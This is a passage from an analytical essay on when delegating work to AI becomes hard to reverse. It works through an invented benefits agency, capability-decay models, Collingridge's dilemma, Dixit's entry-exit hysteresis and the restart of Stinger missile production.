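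But reversal was unusually easy for these schools. Students had been doing their own schoolwork until a few years earlier, the teachers were still there, and the districts did not have to recruit anyone to replace the AI. Announcing a ban is also easier than enforcing one, particularly on homework. The schools are more like Britain's immature pension scheme than like an agency that has relied on AI for ten years.

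### What the agency would ask voters to pay

Suppose that each assessor costs the benefits agency $80,000 a year. The 3,750 needed to decide all 3 million claims would cost $300 million a year, three times what the agency spent on assessors before it delegated the work. Its present 400 practitioners cost $32 million. The agency could also choose one of the cheaper responses from the previous section, but each of them moves some of the cost from taxpayers to claimants:

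| Response | Assessors | Cost a year | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | 3,750 | $300 million | Taxpayers, and departments that want the money |
| Simpler rules | 1,875 | $150 million | Claimants with unusual circumstances |
| Triage | About 1,560 | $125 million | People whom a quick check wrongly refuses |
| Old volume | 1,250 | $100 million | Up to 2 million claimants turned away |
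| Urgent claims only | 375 | $30 million | Everyone whose claim can wait |

Whether $300 million a year is too much depends on who pays. In a country with 30 million taxpayers, it comes to $10 each, and a government that cared about the matter could find the money. The head of the agency could not, because the agency's budget shrank when the assessors left. The country might therefore be able to recover a function that the agency could not recover on its own. If ministers had spent the original savings on higher benefits, they would now have to cut those benefits or raise taxes to pay for the reversal.

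The agency would also have its own double-payment problem, because it would have to keep paying for the AI while it trained people to take over. If trainees receive full pay, each costs $120,000 over 18 months before deciding any claims, so training the missing 3,350 would cost about $400 million. Even on the fastest schedule, ignoring departures, the handback takes four and a half years, which is longer than many governments last. The ministers who raised the money might leave office before anybody saw the benefit, and their successors could save a great deal by cancelling the programme halfway.

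A serious failure would change this calculation. If auditors found that the AI had wrongly refused 100,000 families, $300 million might seem small compared with the compensation. Under the political criterion, the agency could count as past recovery the day before the audit and recoverable the day after, even though its staff and training times had not changed.

### Measuring willingness before the decision

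The criterion becomes true by definition if an analyst infers *C* from what ministers do. The cost counts as more than they would bear if they keep the AI, and as bearable if they take the work back. The criterion is then useless as a warning, because the only evidence for *C* is the decision that *C* is supposed to predict.

Opinion polls are available earlier, but respondents don't have to pay the amount they name. Someone who tells a pollster that human judgement is worth $10 a year may still vote against the tax. Ballot measures are better evidence because voters have to live with the result, though few governments would hold one on how an agency processes claims. Past budgets may be more useful than either. If the legislature has never raised the agency's administrative budget by more than $50 million in a year, an analyst has reason to doubt, even before anyone proposes it, that the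 legislature will approve several times that amount.

Smaller spending decisions also give some evidence of whether ministers would fund a reversal. The agency is about 64 practitioners short of the reserve it needs for a sudden loss, and they would cost about $5 million a year. Ministers who refuse to pay that are unlikely to pay $300 million for a full handback, unless something frightens them first. Agreeing to fund the reserve would be weaker evidence that they would fund a handback, since a small reserve is a cheap way to look prepared.

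All these measures describe willingness in ordinary times, but institutions often reconsider an AI because something unusual has happened. Estimating *C* under stated conditions would be more informative. For example, a ministry could declare in advance that it would spend up to $150 million a year to take claims back if audits showed that the AI was deciding one in twenty wrongly, and it could publish the audits. Politicians could still break this promise, but the public would be able to see that they had.

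A declaration of this kind would also help to distinguish contentment with a system from capture by it. A ministry that keeps an accurate and popular system may simply prefer it, as building owners prefer automatic lifts. If the system fails the ministry's own standard and the ministry still cannot bring itself to act, the case is much closer to what Alfour meant in his reply. The test works only if the ministry still has people who can carry out the audits without relying on the AI or its supplier.

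Reversal also depends on whether ministers are willing to pay *C*. The agency loses 40 practitioners a year, and each one who leaves without a successor adds $120,000 to the cost of training replacements. Ministers who find the cost too high this year will face a higher one next year and may be less willing to begin the reversal.

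## When decline feeds itself

Delay and cost can therefore drive each other up, and another definition of irreversibility concerns loops of this kind. A function is lost when human capability has fallen so low that removing the AI no longer brings it back:

*H* < *c*

Here *H* is human capability, from 0 (nobody can do the work) to 1 (full competence), and *c* is the critical level below which capability stays low or keeps falling even if people start doing all the work again.

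This definition is a more literal reading of "no return" than the others. Under the time and political criteria, people could still recover a lost function, but too slowly or with too much sacrifice. Under this one, going back to the old arrangement would not restore the function.

### Two valleys and a ridge

A ball resting in a valley rolls back after a small push. If a larger push takes it over a ridge into another valley, it stays there when the pushing stops. This is *hysteresis*, a system's failure to return to its earlier state when the cause of the change is gone.

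A benefits agency could settle into either of two stable states. In one, assessors decide many claims and stay good at it, so managers keep sending them claims. In the other, assessors are out of practice and make more mistakes than the AI, so managers send them fewer claims and they get even less practice. Two agencies with the same AI, budget and caseload could end up in different states because of their histories.

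A slow return is different from hysteresis. If the landscape has a single valley full of mud, the ball may take years to reach the bottom, but it will get there without another push.

### A model of capability and delegation

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, turned this idea into a pair of equations. In their notation, which the rest of this discussion follows, *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate and *K* is the AI's capability. Human capability changes at the rate

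d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

The first term represents learning, which happens at a rate α and only through the tasks people still do (1 − *D*). People learn faster when they already have some capability to build on, but more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − *H*). The small number ε, set at 0.01, lets people with no capability start learning, for example through outside education. The second term represents forgetting, which happens at a rate β and increases with the share of work delegated.

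Delegation changes at the rate

d*D*/d*t* = γ(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*²(1 − *D*)

People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also delegate because others do, and the δ term represents this social pressure.

The important fixed points, where neither quantity changes, are the bottoms of the two valleys. One is full capability with no delegation, which is stable as long as *K* is below 1. The other is no capability with full delegation, which is stable whatever the value of *K*. Between them lies a saddle point, which is part of the ridge. (No capability with no delegation is also a fixed point if ε is zero, but an unstable one.)

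A more capable AI moves the ridge closer to the healthy state. With the standard settings in Park and colleagues' simulations (α = 0.05, β = 0.03, γ = δ = 0.5), the saddle point is at about *H* = 0.77 and *D* = 0.27 for an AI of capability *K* = 0.5. For *K* = 0.9, it is at about *H* = 0.96 and *D* = 0.06, so close to the healthy state that a small increase in delegation could start a collapse. At *K* = 1, the saddle point meets the healthy state and the healthy valley disappears.

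### Where the figure of 0.85 comes from

The equations therefore tip at *K* = 1. The threshold of about 0.85 that Park and colleagues report comes from a simulation of 100 people over 200 time steps, with random variation that can push people over the ridge early. They ran it 50 times for each value of *K*. Average capability at the end stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80, but fell to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95. Other settings moved the threshold to between roughly 0.82 and 0.92.

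The simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. In a system with two stable states, the outcome depends on the starting point, and further runs by Park and colleagues confirm this. The figure of 0.85 probably depends partly on these starting values, as well as on the random variation.

They also tested rules that make people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. These are the results for an AI of capability 0.9:

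| Share of tasks done without AI | Final human capability |
|---|---|
| No rule | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A 20% rule nearly doubles final capability, to 0.305, which is a large effect for one day a week. But that is less than two-fifths of people's starting level, so the rule does not preserve most of their capability, contrary to the paper's introduction. Keeping more than half of full competence takes a 40% rule.

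Breakdowns have a similar effect in the model because they force people to practise. Final capability rises from 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI to 0.346 with one that is unavailable a quarter of the time. But the model leaves out the harm breakdowns do, and an agency could get the same practice from planned days without AI.

Delegating one skill might also free people to improve another. When Park and colleagues added a second skill, total capability rose modestly if people spent all the time they saved on that second skill. The gain lasted only while the AI was poor at it.

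### What the data support

Park and colleagues took forgetting rates from published studies of people who had relied on AI or other automation:

| Skill | Fall in performance | Period | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam performance | 17% | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | 30% | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
| Flying | 38% | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

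The reported factor of about 25 between these rates comes from dividing a rate per session by a rate per month. In the same unit, the colonoscopy rate is about 0.09 per month, more than 40 times the rate for flying. Each rate was also fitted to a single measured decline, which the formula was bound to match exactly, so the fits cannot show whether skills fade as the model assumes.

A larger test used mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. With three parameters, the model accounted for about 95% of the variation in 102 scores from 15 countries. But Park and colleagues filled in *D* from each country's internet adoption and left out the second equation, in which falling capability leads to more delegation. The good fit therefore cannot show that the decline feeds itself, even if the internet did cause it.

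Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports the decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call a hypothesis derived from the model. Testing it would take studies that follow people over time and look for a sudden drop in skill as AI improves, and for recoveries that stall after the AI is withdrawn.

### A threshold that models have already passed

To estimate *K* for real systems, Park and colleagues took each AI model's scores on tests of general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and divided them by an expert's scores. They capped each ratio at 1 and took the average. GPT-4 scored 0.86 in March 2023, or 0.83 with a less favourable estimate of its bar exam result. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 both reached 0.94 in 2024, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. By this measure, AI had clearly passed the threshold almost two years before the paper appeared.

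If the threshold is real, it was identified too late for anyone to know it was approaching. It could still help people anticipate the loss that follows, because skills take time to decline after a better model comes out. At the fitted rates, endoscopists would have months to respond and pilots would have decades. The practice rules also raised capability at *K* = 0.9, which is above the threshold, so the function can still recover after passing it.

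The measure is also weak as a warning because it gives the same reading for an agency that has delegated nothing as for one that has dismissed its last assessor. It is also already so close to its cap of 1 that it can rise very little. An institution would learn more by measuring its own *H* and *D*.

### How long recovery takes in the model

The main claim still needs testing, namely that capability does not come back when the AI is gone. Park and colleagues argue that recovery from near zero takes a time of about 1/(αε), and that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI. Their own first equation gives a different answer. With no delegation, *D* is zero and the forgetting term disappears:

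d*H*/d*t* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)

This is positive for every *H* below 1, so capability always rises. Separating the variables and integrating from *H* = 0 to *H* = ½ gives the time to reach half of full capability:

*t* = ln((1 + 2ε)/ε) / (α(1 + ε))

For ε = 0.01 the logarithm is 4.62, and the time is about 4.6/α. With α = 0.05, that is 92 steps. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 steps for the same recovery, which is 1/(αε). That figure holds learning at its slow initial speed, but in the equation people learn faster as their capability grows. Even at the initial speed, they would be halfway after 1,000 steps. Elsewhere, Park and colleagues report a recovery time of 77.8 for the same ε, which matches the logarithmic formula if people start from a capability of 0.01.

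Recovery time depends on the logarithm of ε, so a tenfold reduction in ε, from 0.01 to 0.001, lengthens recovery only from 92 steps to 138. The same kind of growth is why 16 assessors were enough, under generous assumptions, for the ministers' ten-year plan.

The learning rate matters much more, since halving α doubles the recovery time. But α is a rate per unit of time, and the paper uses three values with different units:

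| Value of α | Where it is used | Time from zero to half capability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Simulations, per step of no stated length | 92 steps |
| 1.0 | Estimating the forgetting rates | 4.6 sessions, weeks or months |
| 0.013 | PISA scores, apparently per year | About 350 years |

The forgetting rate fitted to the scores behind the last row is only 0.004. At that rate, ten years of full delegation would lower capability from 0.64, the average for rich countries in 2003, to about 0.61, and people would regain the difference in about eight years. The last row therefore doesn't justify talk of centuries. With the simulation's rates, falling from 0.8 to 0.01 under full delegation takes 146 steps and climbing back takes 105, so recovery is faster than loss with both pairs of rates.

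The agency could estimate α from its own training records. If 18 months of training takes a newcomer from zero to a capability of 0.9, α is about 0.37 per month, and reaching half capability takes about a year. This assumes there are enough teachers. If the agency had closed its training school, α could be far lower, and recovery really could take decades. Park and colleagues recommend protecting training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships, which is good advice even if their estimate of recovery time is wrong.

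### Why the model still has a trap

The trap must lie in the second equation if recovery always happens without delegation. When people have lost their skills and a mediocre AI replaces an excellent one, they keep delegating because even the mediocre AI is better than they are. This is true hysteresis, since going back to the old AI does not bring back the old capability. In the equations, full dependence stays stable even when *K* is zero, because social pressure alone keeps people delegating, although real people would presumably stop sending claims to a machine that could not decide any.

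They could also recover while still delegating some of the work. At the simulation's rates, capability climbs from near zero whenever people delegate less than 62.5% of the work (α/(α + β)). If they delegated half, capability would settle at about 0.4.

By the strict definition, therefore, no function in this model is ever lost, because no critical level *c* exists once delegation stops. If the AI is suddenly lost, delegation ends and capability starts to rise, so the time criterion applies, which asks whether capability rises quickly enough. While the AI keeps working, capability stays low because nobody chooses to practise, which is close to the political criterion. The model mainly adds an explanation of how slow recovery and unwillingness to practise can reinforce each other.

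### Irreversibility in three other models

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models governments that hand decisions to very advanced AI. Human capacity to challenge those decisions shrinks every year:

*C*(*t* + 1) = *C*(*t*) × (1 − 0.08*D*(*t*) − 0.09*u*(*t*))

where *C* is capacity, *D* is again the share delegated, and *u* is 1 if the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. The equation has no term for rebuilding. Even if a government delegates nothing and uses all its capacity, *C* only stays where it is. Every loss is therefore permanent, however small, because of the way Sahoo wrote the equation.

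The same paper separately describes a "reversibility threshold", the level of capacity below which rebuilding would cost so much, in competition with spending on AI, that no institution would choose to pay for it. Sahoo expects governments to reach this threshold in 15 to 20 years, or anywhere from 8 to 50 across the rates tested, but doesn't give the threshold a value. A government that delegated everything and used none of its capacity would have between 2% and 6% of it left after 15 to 20 years. Sahoo also reports that a full set of reforms would let capacity recover, but capacity cannot recover under the printed equation.

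As evidence, Sahoo cites a 39% fall in American federal spending on prevention between 2007 and 2024, which did not reverse when the economy recovered. This shows that a budget can stay low after a crisis, but it doesn't measure skill. The figures also look unreliable, since Sahoo says the $150 billion spent in 2007 was about 86% of all federal spending, which was actually in the trillions.

In *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression*, Battu (2026) builds recovery into the model, just as Sahoo builds in its absence. In Battu's model, when an AI offers a solution before a person has thought of any alternatives, the person's later thinking narrows around that solution. After the help stops, the narrowing fades at a constant proportional rate. Battu calls this "not equilibrium hysteresis" because everyone eventually returns to the same state.

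How long recovery takes depends partly on when the help comes. Battu compares people who get help before exploring alone with people who get the same amount of help afterward. If people generate ideas faster than the narrowing fades, those who got help first end up narrower. With the paper's illustrative numbers, they are about 2.5 times as narrow when the help stops and need nearly eight more time units to recover, twice the length of the help. Battu proposes an experiment to test this, but nobody has run it yet. If the prediction holds, an agency should let trainees attempt a claim before they see the AI's answer. Battu adds that permanent loss would need further assumptions, for example that narrowing makes it harder to generate new ideas later, or that people can develop the ability only during a limited period.

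*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee and Singh, 2026) presents an irreversibility result that does not depend on declining skills. In its model, an organisation gives each task to whichever worker, human or AI, costs less after an allowance for risk. Banerjee and Singh prove that once the AI is cheaper than a given person, the organisation never goes back to that person. The proof assumes that switching costs are negligible, and that the AI's cost never rises while human costs and organisational rules stay fixed, so an AI that is cheaper today stays cheaper. Banerjee and Singh say that the irreversibility "is not absolute".

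The model's assumption about switching costs makes it nearly the opposite of hysteresis. In the invented agency, a human decision takes two hours of an assessor's time and costs about $100. If an audit raised the AI's risk-adjusted cost to $120 a claim, the model would return every claim to people the same day, which would require 3,750 trained assessors to be available immediately. The model describes an organisation that does not want to return to human decisions, and it omits everything that might prevent an organisation from returning if it wanted to.

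### A tipping point at the agency

None of the four models has a critical level below which practice fails to restore capability, but the agency's figures imply one. Suppose the AI has failed and the agency keeps 375 people on urgent claims so that it can decide them all, leaving only the rest to teach. As before, each year each teacher trains two new assessors and 10% of all practitioners leave.

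With 410 practitioners and a training scheme already running, 35 people teach. The agency gains 70 new assessors a year and loses 41, so the next year it has more teachers and grows faster. With 385 practitioners, only ten teach, and the agency gains 20 assessors and loses about 39. Within a year it has too few people even for the urgent claims, and nobody is left to teach. Gains and losses balance at about 395 practitioners, which is the people criterion's threshold. Below that number, the decline continues even though the AI is already gone.

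The tipping point depends on the promise to decide every urgent claim. If the agency paid some urgent claimants a provisional amount and needed only 300 people to decide the rest, the tipping point would fall to about 316, so a workforce of 385 would grow.

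## The case against a single point of no return

The agency could lower its tipping point without hiring anyone, just by changing one promise to claimants. Sceptics think this is typical, and that a point of no return depends both on the agency and on what someone is prepared to do about the problem.

### The ball and the net

A commenter on the LessWrong post in which Kokotajlo defined the point of no return made this argument with the example of a falling 1 kg ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. The ball's speed rises by 9.8 metres per second every second, so a net that can absorb 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum can stop it during the first second, and a net twice as strong can stop it during the first two. It would therefore make no sense to use the point of no return to decide how strong a net to buy.

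The commenter also doubted that anyone could identify the last moment at which people can influence something as large as AI. People lost some of that influence when OpenAI was founded, some when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem in 1960, and some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection. An AI takeover would be a physical event with a date, but the loss of the ability to prevent one can be dated only after someone specifies which alternatives count.

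Kokotajlo, who had already conceded in the post that influence might fade over years, replied that he meant a loss relative to the influence people have now. The point of no return is then when they have lost most of that influence. This answers the objection about the ancient Greeks, but "most" is still vague. Another participant pointed out that people will also learn more about the problem over time, so their ability to solve it could grow.

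The benefits agency shows how far apart the dates can be. Suppose that it recruits nobody and continues to lose 10% of its 400 practitioners a year:

| What people must be able to do | When the agency loses the ability |
|---|---|
| Decide every claim within a year of a sudden loss | Already lost |
| Decide all urgent claims at once and train enough successors | In about six weeks |
| Decide all urgent claims at once, with nobody teaching | In about seven months |
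| Decide every claim within ten years, while the AI keeps running | In about 27 years |

The last date is when the agency falls below the 23 practitioners that a ten-year handback needs on the fastest training schedule. All four dates are correct, so anyone who says that the agency has passed its point of no return, but doesn't give the terms, could mean any of them.

The general form of the definition avoids this problem by requiring the set of actions, the service level and the deadline to be stated. A date that depends on the available tools can still be useful, just as drivers need to know a car's stopping distance even though it depends on the brakes, the speed and the road.

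### Paying to keep a decision correctable

A sceptic can accept a definition with stated terms and still think it addresses the wrong question. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society faces a dilemma: people can easily change a technology while it is new but do not yet know what to change, and by the time they know, change has become slow and expensive. His example was the car, which nobody in 1908 could have connected with modern air pollution. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a later review of the problem, explains that harmful effects become evident only as people deploy a technology, scale it up and build it into the economy, steps that also make it hard to remove.

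Collingridge looked for decisions that are easy to correct, rather than for the last safe date. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes him as defining these as decisions whose mistakes can be discovered quickly and cheaply and do little damage, which can also be undone quickly and cheaply. Speed, expense and damage are all matters of degree. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe his related idea of "control cost", the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. He advised choosing an option with low fixed costs when the control cost is not known in advance, so that less money is lost if the option turns out badly.

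Suppose one agency rents an AI system by the month for a single region and keeps its assessors everywhere else. Another buys a national system, rebuilds its offices around it and closes its training school. Neither has necessarily passed a point of no return, but the second would have to pay far more to reverse its decision. The second agency's system also has most of the features that Collingridge associated with inflexible technologies such as nuclear power: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure.

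He also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning. Planners build extra power stations in case demand grows, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast. An agency that buys AI capacity for 5 million claims as a precaution might attract the extra claims in the same way and then need the capacity.

Croy objects that correctability costs money and that, by Collingridge's own account, nobody can estimate its price or benefits while a technology is new. Mistakes are certain to happen, but they may be too rare or trivial to justify an expensive safeguard. Croy adds that some goals, such as finding a cure for AIDS, are urgent enough to justify a less flexible approach.

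The objection about price is weaker for delegation than for the car in 1908. Before an agency hands over its claims, it knows what an assessor costs and how long training takes, but it knows much less about how often the AI will fail. Spending $5 million a year on the missing reserve of practitioners to prevent $250 million of harm in a sudden loss is worthwhile only if the chance of such a loss is above about 2% a year. Few institutions could estimate that chance with confidence.

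Croy's own, more modest proposal is that when people know little about a technology, they should pursue several alternatives and make sure some are easy to correct. For a country with many benefits offices, this could mean keeping human assessors in some offices instead of a reserve of them in every office.

### The gap between entering and leaving

Economists have worked out how the cost of changing course affects the decision to change. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, considered a firm that must pay a sunk cost, which it cannot get back, to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves at random. The firm does best to enter only when the price is well above what would cover its costs, and to leave only when the price is well below that level. Between these two trigger prices, it carries on with whatever it was already doing.

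Suppose that installing the AI costs the agency $105 million and returning to people costs $420 million, most of it for training. At 5% interest, $1 million a year forever, starting now, is worth $21 million. If the agency knew that costs would never change, it would adopt the AI when that saved more than $5 million a year (105/21). It would go back when, counting the harm from wrong decisions, the AI cost over $20 million a year more than people (420/21).

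Now suppose that next year the AI's cost relative to people will rise or fall by $30 million, with equal odds, and then stay there. Let *x* be the AI's extra cost this year, in millions. The value of returning to people now is

21*x* − 420

If the agency waits a year, it can return only if the AI gets worse. The value of waiting is

½ × (21(*x* + 30) − 420) / 1.05 = 10*x* + 100

These are equal when *x* is about 47. Below that, the agency does better to keep an AI that is losing it money, because the AI may improve and make the $420 million a waste. The same reasoning makes it more reluctant to adopt AI in the first place:

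| Situation | Adopts AI when it saves more than | Returns to people when AI costs more by |
|---|---|---|
| Costs never change | $5 million a year | $20 million a year |
| Costs may change next year | $32 million | $47 million |
| Costs may change, and switching is 90% cheaper | $25.5 million | $27 million |

The last row also allows for a second switch after a year, which would sometimes be profitable at those prices. Cutting switching costs by 90% narrows the gap between the triggers by only about a third. This fits Dixit's finding that, in a model where prices keep moving, the gap is significant even when sunk costs are small.

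Two agencies could therefore face the same prices and make opposite choices, each for good reasons. If the AI cost $40 million a year more than people, an agency that already used it would keep it, while one that still used assessors would not adopt it. An observer might conclude that the first agency could no longer go back, but it would if the extra cost rose by another $8 million. Real firms behave somewhat like this, staying in business for long periods while making operating losses, as Dixit (1992) notes in *Investment and Hysteresis*.

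Sunk costs do not always make people persist. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, modelled research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may quickly abandon one as its prospects decline, sometimes while still expecting a profit. A programme to rebuild a lost skill may resemble such a project if its success is uncertain. Ministers might then be slow to start returning a function to people and quick to cancel the attempt.

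The example also supports the sceptics' claim that no particular date is special. Departures add at most $4.8 million a year to the cost of returning to people. After ten years without recruits, the agency would have lost about 260 practitioners. Yet the extra annual cost at which it would return to people would have risen only from about $47 million to $49 million.

### AI as a teacher of the work it took over

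In these calculations, the cost of returning a function to people only rises. AI might lower it by recording how practitioners work and teaching those methods to newcomers.

The hope for computer tutors is older than today's AI. Croy describes research by Bloom and his associates, who found that students with a personal tutor scored two standard deviations higher than students in classes of 30. That would put the average tutored student ahead of about 98% of the class. In 1979 Patrick Suppes predicted that by 2020 or shortly after, computer tutors would hold the kind of dialogue Socrates wanted. Designers of early tutoring programs tried to write down a tutor's rules so that a computer could follow them, which is difficult when much of the skill is tacit. Current AI systems can learn from examples, so nobody has to write down every rule.

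Bloom's result concerned human tutors, so it is weak evidence about how quickly an AI could train benefits assessors. But if AI tutoring halved the agency's training time to nine months, training the missing 3,350 assessors would cost about $200 million less. In the example with uncertain costs, the agency would then return to human assessors when the AI cost an extra $38 million a year, instead of $47 million.

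Recording could help preserve knowledge that practitioners do not realise they have. A complete record of materials and methods could have captured the impurity in Fogbank even if nobody knew it mattered. An AI system that followed assessors through thousands of claims might similarly record habits that no assessor would think to put in a manual. It would have to do this before the assessors left and while they still made their own decisions, because a record of them approving the AI's answers would mostly teach trainees to do the same.

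The main objection is that this help may disappear when it is most needed. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the tutor may stop working on the same day as the claims system, unless the agency has a copy it can run itself. If auditors find that the AI has been making wrong decisions, its lessons and worked examples may contain the same mistakes, and practitioners would have to check them before trainees could use them. A court ruling against automated decisions would be less of a problem, because the AI could still teach.

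Relying on the AI tutor could even leave the agency worse off. If the tutor lets each teacher train four new assessors a year instead of two, the agency needs only about 385 practitioners, instead of 395, to decide all urgent claims and replace those who leave. Managers might then let the workforce fall to 390, which leaves 15 people free to teach after urgent claims are covered. With the tutor, they train 60 assessors a year, more than the 39 who leave. If the tutor fails along with the claims system, they train only 30, and the workforce begins to shrink.

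An agency can reduce this risk by keeping the tutor on a separate system, storing teaching materials that work without AI, and regularly training one group of recruits without it. The risk is much smaller during a planned handback, because the AI is still running and people have time to check what it teaches.

### Why institutions still need a line

Defenders of thresholds can argue that a gradual decline is a reason to set one. If returning becomes slightly harder every year, no year is obviously the time to act. A manager who postpones recruitment saves money now and does little damage, and so does the next manager. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge wanted public scrutiny of a technology to continue even after it was entrenched, and wanted people to be willing to reverse deep commitments. But scrutiny can continue for years without anyone having to act.

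People can use a threshold to decide when to change what they are doing. *What's going on with 'crunch time'?*, an essay about AI risk, accepts that important decisions are spread over time and may never bunch together, but still argues that naming a period in which they do is useful as "a flag to switch modes". For example, an agency could decide in advance to reopen its training school if the number of practitioners falls below 440. Nothing dramatic would happen at 440, but managers would not have to win the argument for reopening every year.

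Dixit's model also supports this reply. The price moves continuously, yet the firm does best to wait until the price reaches a trigger before acting. Continuous change is therefore no argument against having a threshold. The triggers depend on the firm's costs and expectations, so they would move if leaving became cheaper. An institution that sets a threshold should state its assumptions and revise the threshold when its tools or duties change. It should not treat a missed threshold as proof that nothing more can be done.

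The sceptics' approach works best for a planned handback. With the AI still running and ten years available, the agency can sensibly ask how much a return would cost this year and how much more next year. Calling the function lost would add little information and might discourage people from trying to take it back.

After a sudden loss, price is a poor guide, because no amount of money will turn recruits into assessors within eight weeks if training takes 18 months. Money can save time only if there are retired staff to rehire, simpler rules to adopt or practitioners to borrow from another agency. Small differences in staffing can also have large effects, as when the agency's workforce grows if it starts at 410 but collapses if it starts at 385. Here the defenders of thresholds have the better case, provided they say which service they are protecting and how long people can wait for it. Manufacturers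 who have tried to reopen closed production lines have some experience of how much time extra money can save.

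## How long it takes to restart a closed production line

Money did little to shorten the restart in the best-documented recent case. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States began sending Ukraine Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, which it had not bought for 18 years. Congress had funded replacements by 1 May, and the Army awarded a $624 million contract later that month. Yet *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production* (Loidolt, 2025) reports that the Pentagon and the manufacturer came to expect no deliveries before mid-2026.

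### The Stinger restart

A Stinger is a heat-seeking missile that one soldier can fire from the shoulder. The Army first fielded it in 1981. By 2022 the Army had full stocks, was extending the life of its old missiles and was looking for a successor, so it had no reason to buy more.

Raytheon, which makes the Stinger missile, first ran into trouble with parts. In April 2022 its chief executive, Greg Hayes, told investors that some components were no longer on sale and that engineers would have to redesign electronics in the missile and its seeker, which finds the target (Selinger, *Increasing Stinger missile production will take time, Raytheon CEO says*). One obsolete part belonged to the seeker's detector, and its replacement had to behave exactly like the original and pass a series of tests before Raytheon could build it into missiles.

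The other difficulty was a shortage of skilled workers, because Stingers are assembled by hand and most of the people who knew how had retired. Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* describes how Raytheon brought back former employees in their 70s to teach new ones and took old test equipment out of warehouses. Automating the work would have meant redesigning the seeker and certifying the weapon again, so the new workers had to learn 40-year-old methods.

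The schedule slipped as these problems emerged. The original estimate was that production could resume in 2023. In June of that year Wes Kremer, the head of Raytheon, said that missiles would start coming off the line in about 30 months, mainly because it takes time to set up the factory and train people. Thirty months from his remark is December 2025, which fits the Pentagon's delivery date of 2026 much better than November 2024, the date reached by counting from the contract. The wait from the order to mid-2026 is about four years.

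GovCon Wire reported that the contract covered 1,300 missiles and was due to finish on 30 June 2026, though Defense One puts the order at 1,700. How many had reached the Army by late 2026 is unclear. In July, dpa-AFX's *RTX's Raytheon Teams Up With European Firms To Boost Stinger Missile Production* (2026) reported that Raytheon was working with European firms to double output, but that does not show that the missiles under this contract arrived on time.

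### Whether the line had really closed

Kremer told Defense One that the Stinger had been out of production for 20 years, but a year earlier he had talked about filling a current foreign order (Brown, 2022). There is other evidence of activity before the war. MilitaryLeak (2021) reported a $321 million contract for Stinger production in July 2021, and L3Harris (2024) says the supplier of the missile's motors had been making them for decades, for foreign sales and the Army's life-extension programme.

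Both descriptions are partly right. Loidolt found that Raytheon had started and stopped the Stinger line seven times before 2022 to fill foreign orders. The customer often supplied the rare components, and Breaking Defense's *Facing obsolete parts, Raytheon struggling to replace Stingers sent to Ukraine* reports that the foreign buyer in 2022 was doing so. Raytheon could therefore build missiles for a customer who supplied the parts, but not for the US Army, which had none.

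*Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says* (Selinger) reports that the Army planned to raise production by 50%, to 60 missiles a month, by 2025, which implies that the line was making about 40 a month at some point after the invasion. At 40 a month, Raytheon could have built 1,300 missiles in under three years if it had had the parts and no other customers.

Restarting Stinger production was therefore easier than restarting a fully closed line would have been, and it still took years. An agency could similarly misjudge its position if a small team still decides claims that a contractor has already sorted and summarised, because managers may take this as proof that people could decide the rest.

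Loidolt compared the Stinger with three other weapons that the United States sent to Ukraine:

| Weapon | Orders before the war | Change in output, 2022 to 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger | No US orders for 18 years | No replacement missiles delivered |
| Javelin anti-tank missile | Line only minimally active | Up 14% |
| GMLRS guided rocket | Over 26,000 for the US and its partners, 2017 to 2021 | Up 40% |
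| PAC-3 MSE Patriot interceptor | Over 1,000 for the US Army, 2015 to 2021 | Up more than 100% |

All four weapons received emergency money and fast contracts, so these cannot explain the differences. Loidolt attributes the differences to orders and investment before the war, which kept suppliers working and exposed obsolete parts early. The sample is small, and Loidolt did not choose the weapons at random. The Patriot figure also partly reflects an expansion the manufacturer began in 2019, so it is better evidence for the value of starting early than for an ability to react quickly.

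### Artillery shells and the plant in Texas

The US Army was already making 155 mm artillery shells before Russia invaded Ukraine, so its output since then is a test of how fast an open line can grow. It aimed to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025 but had reached only 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to Army Times (2026).

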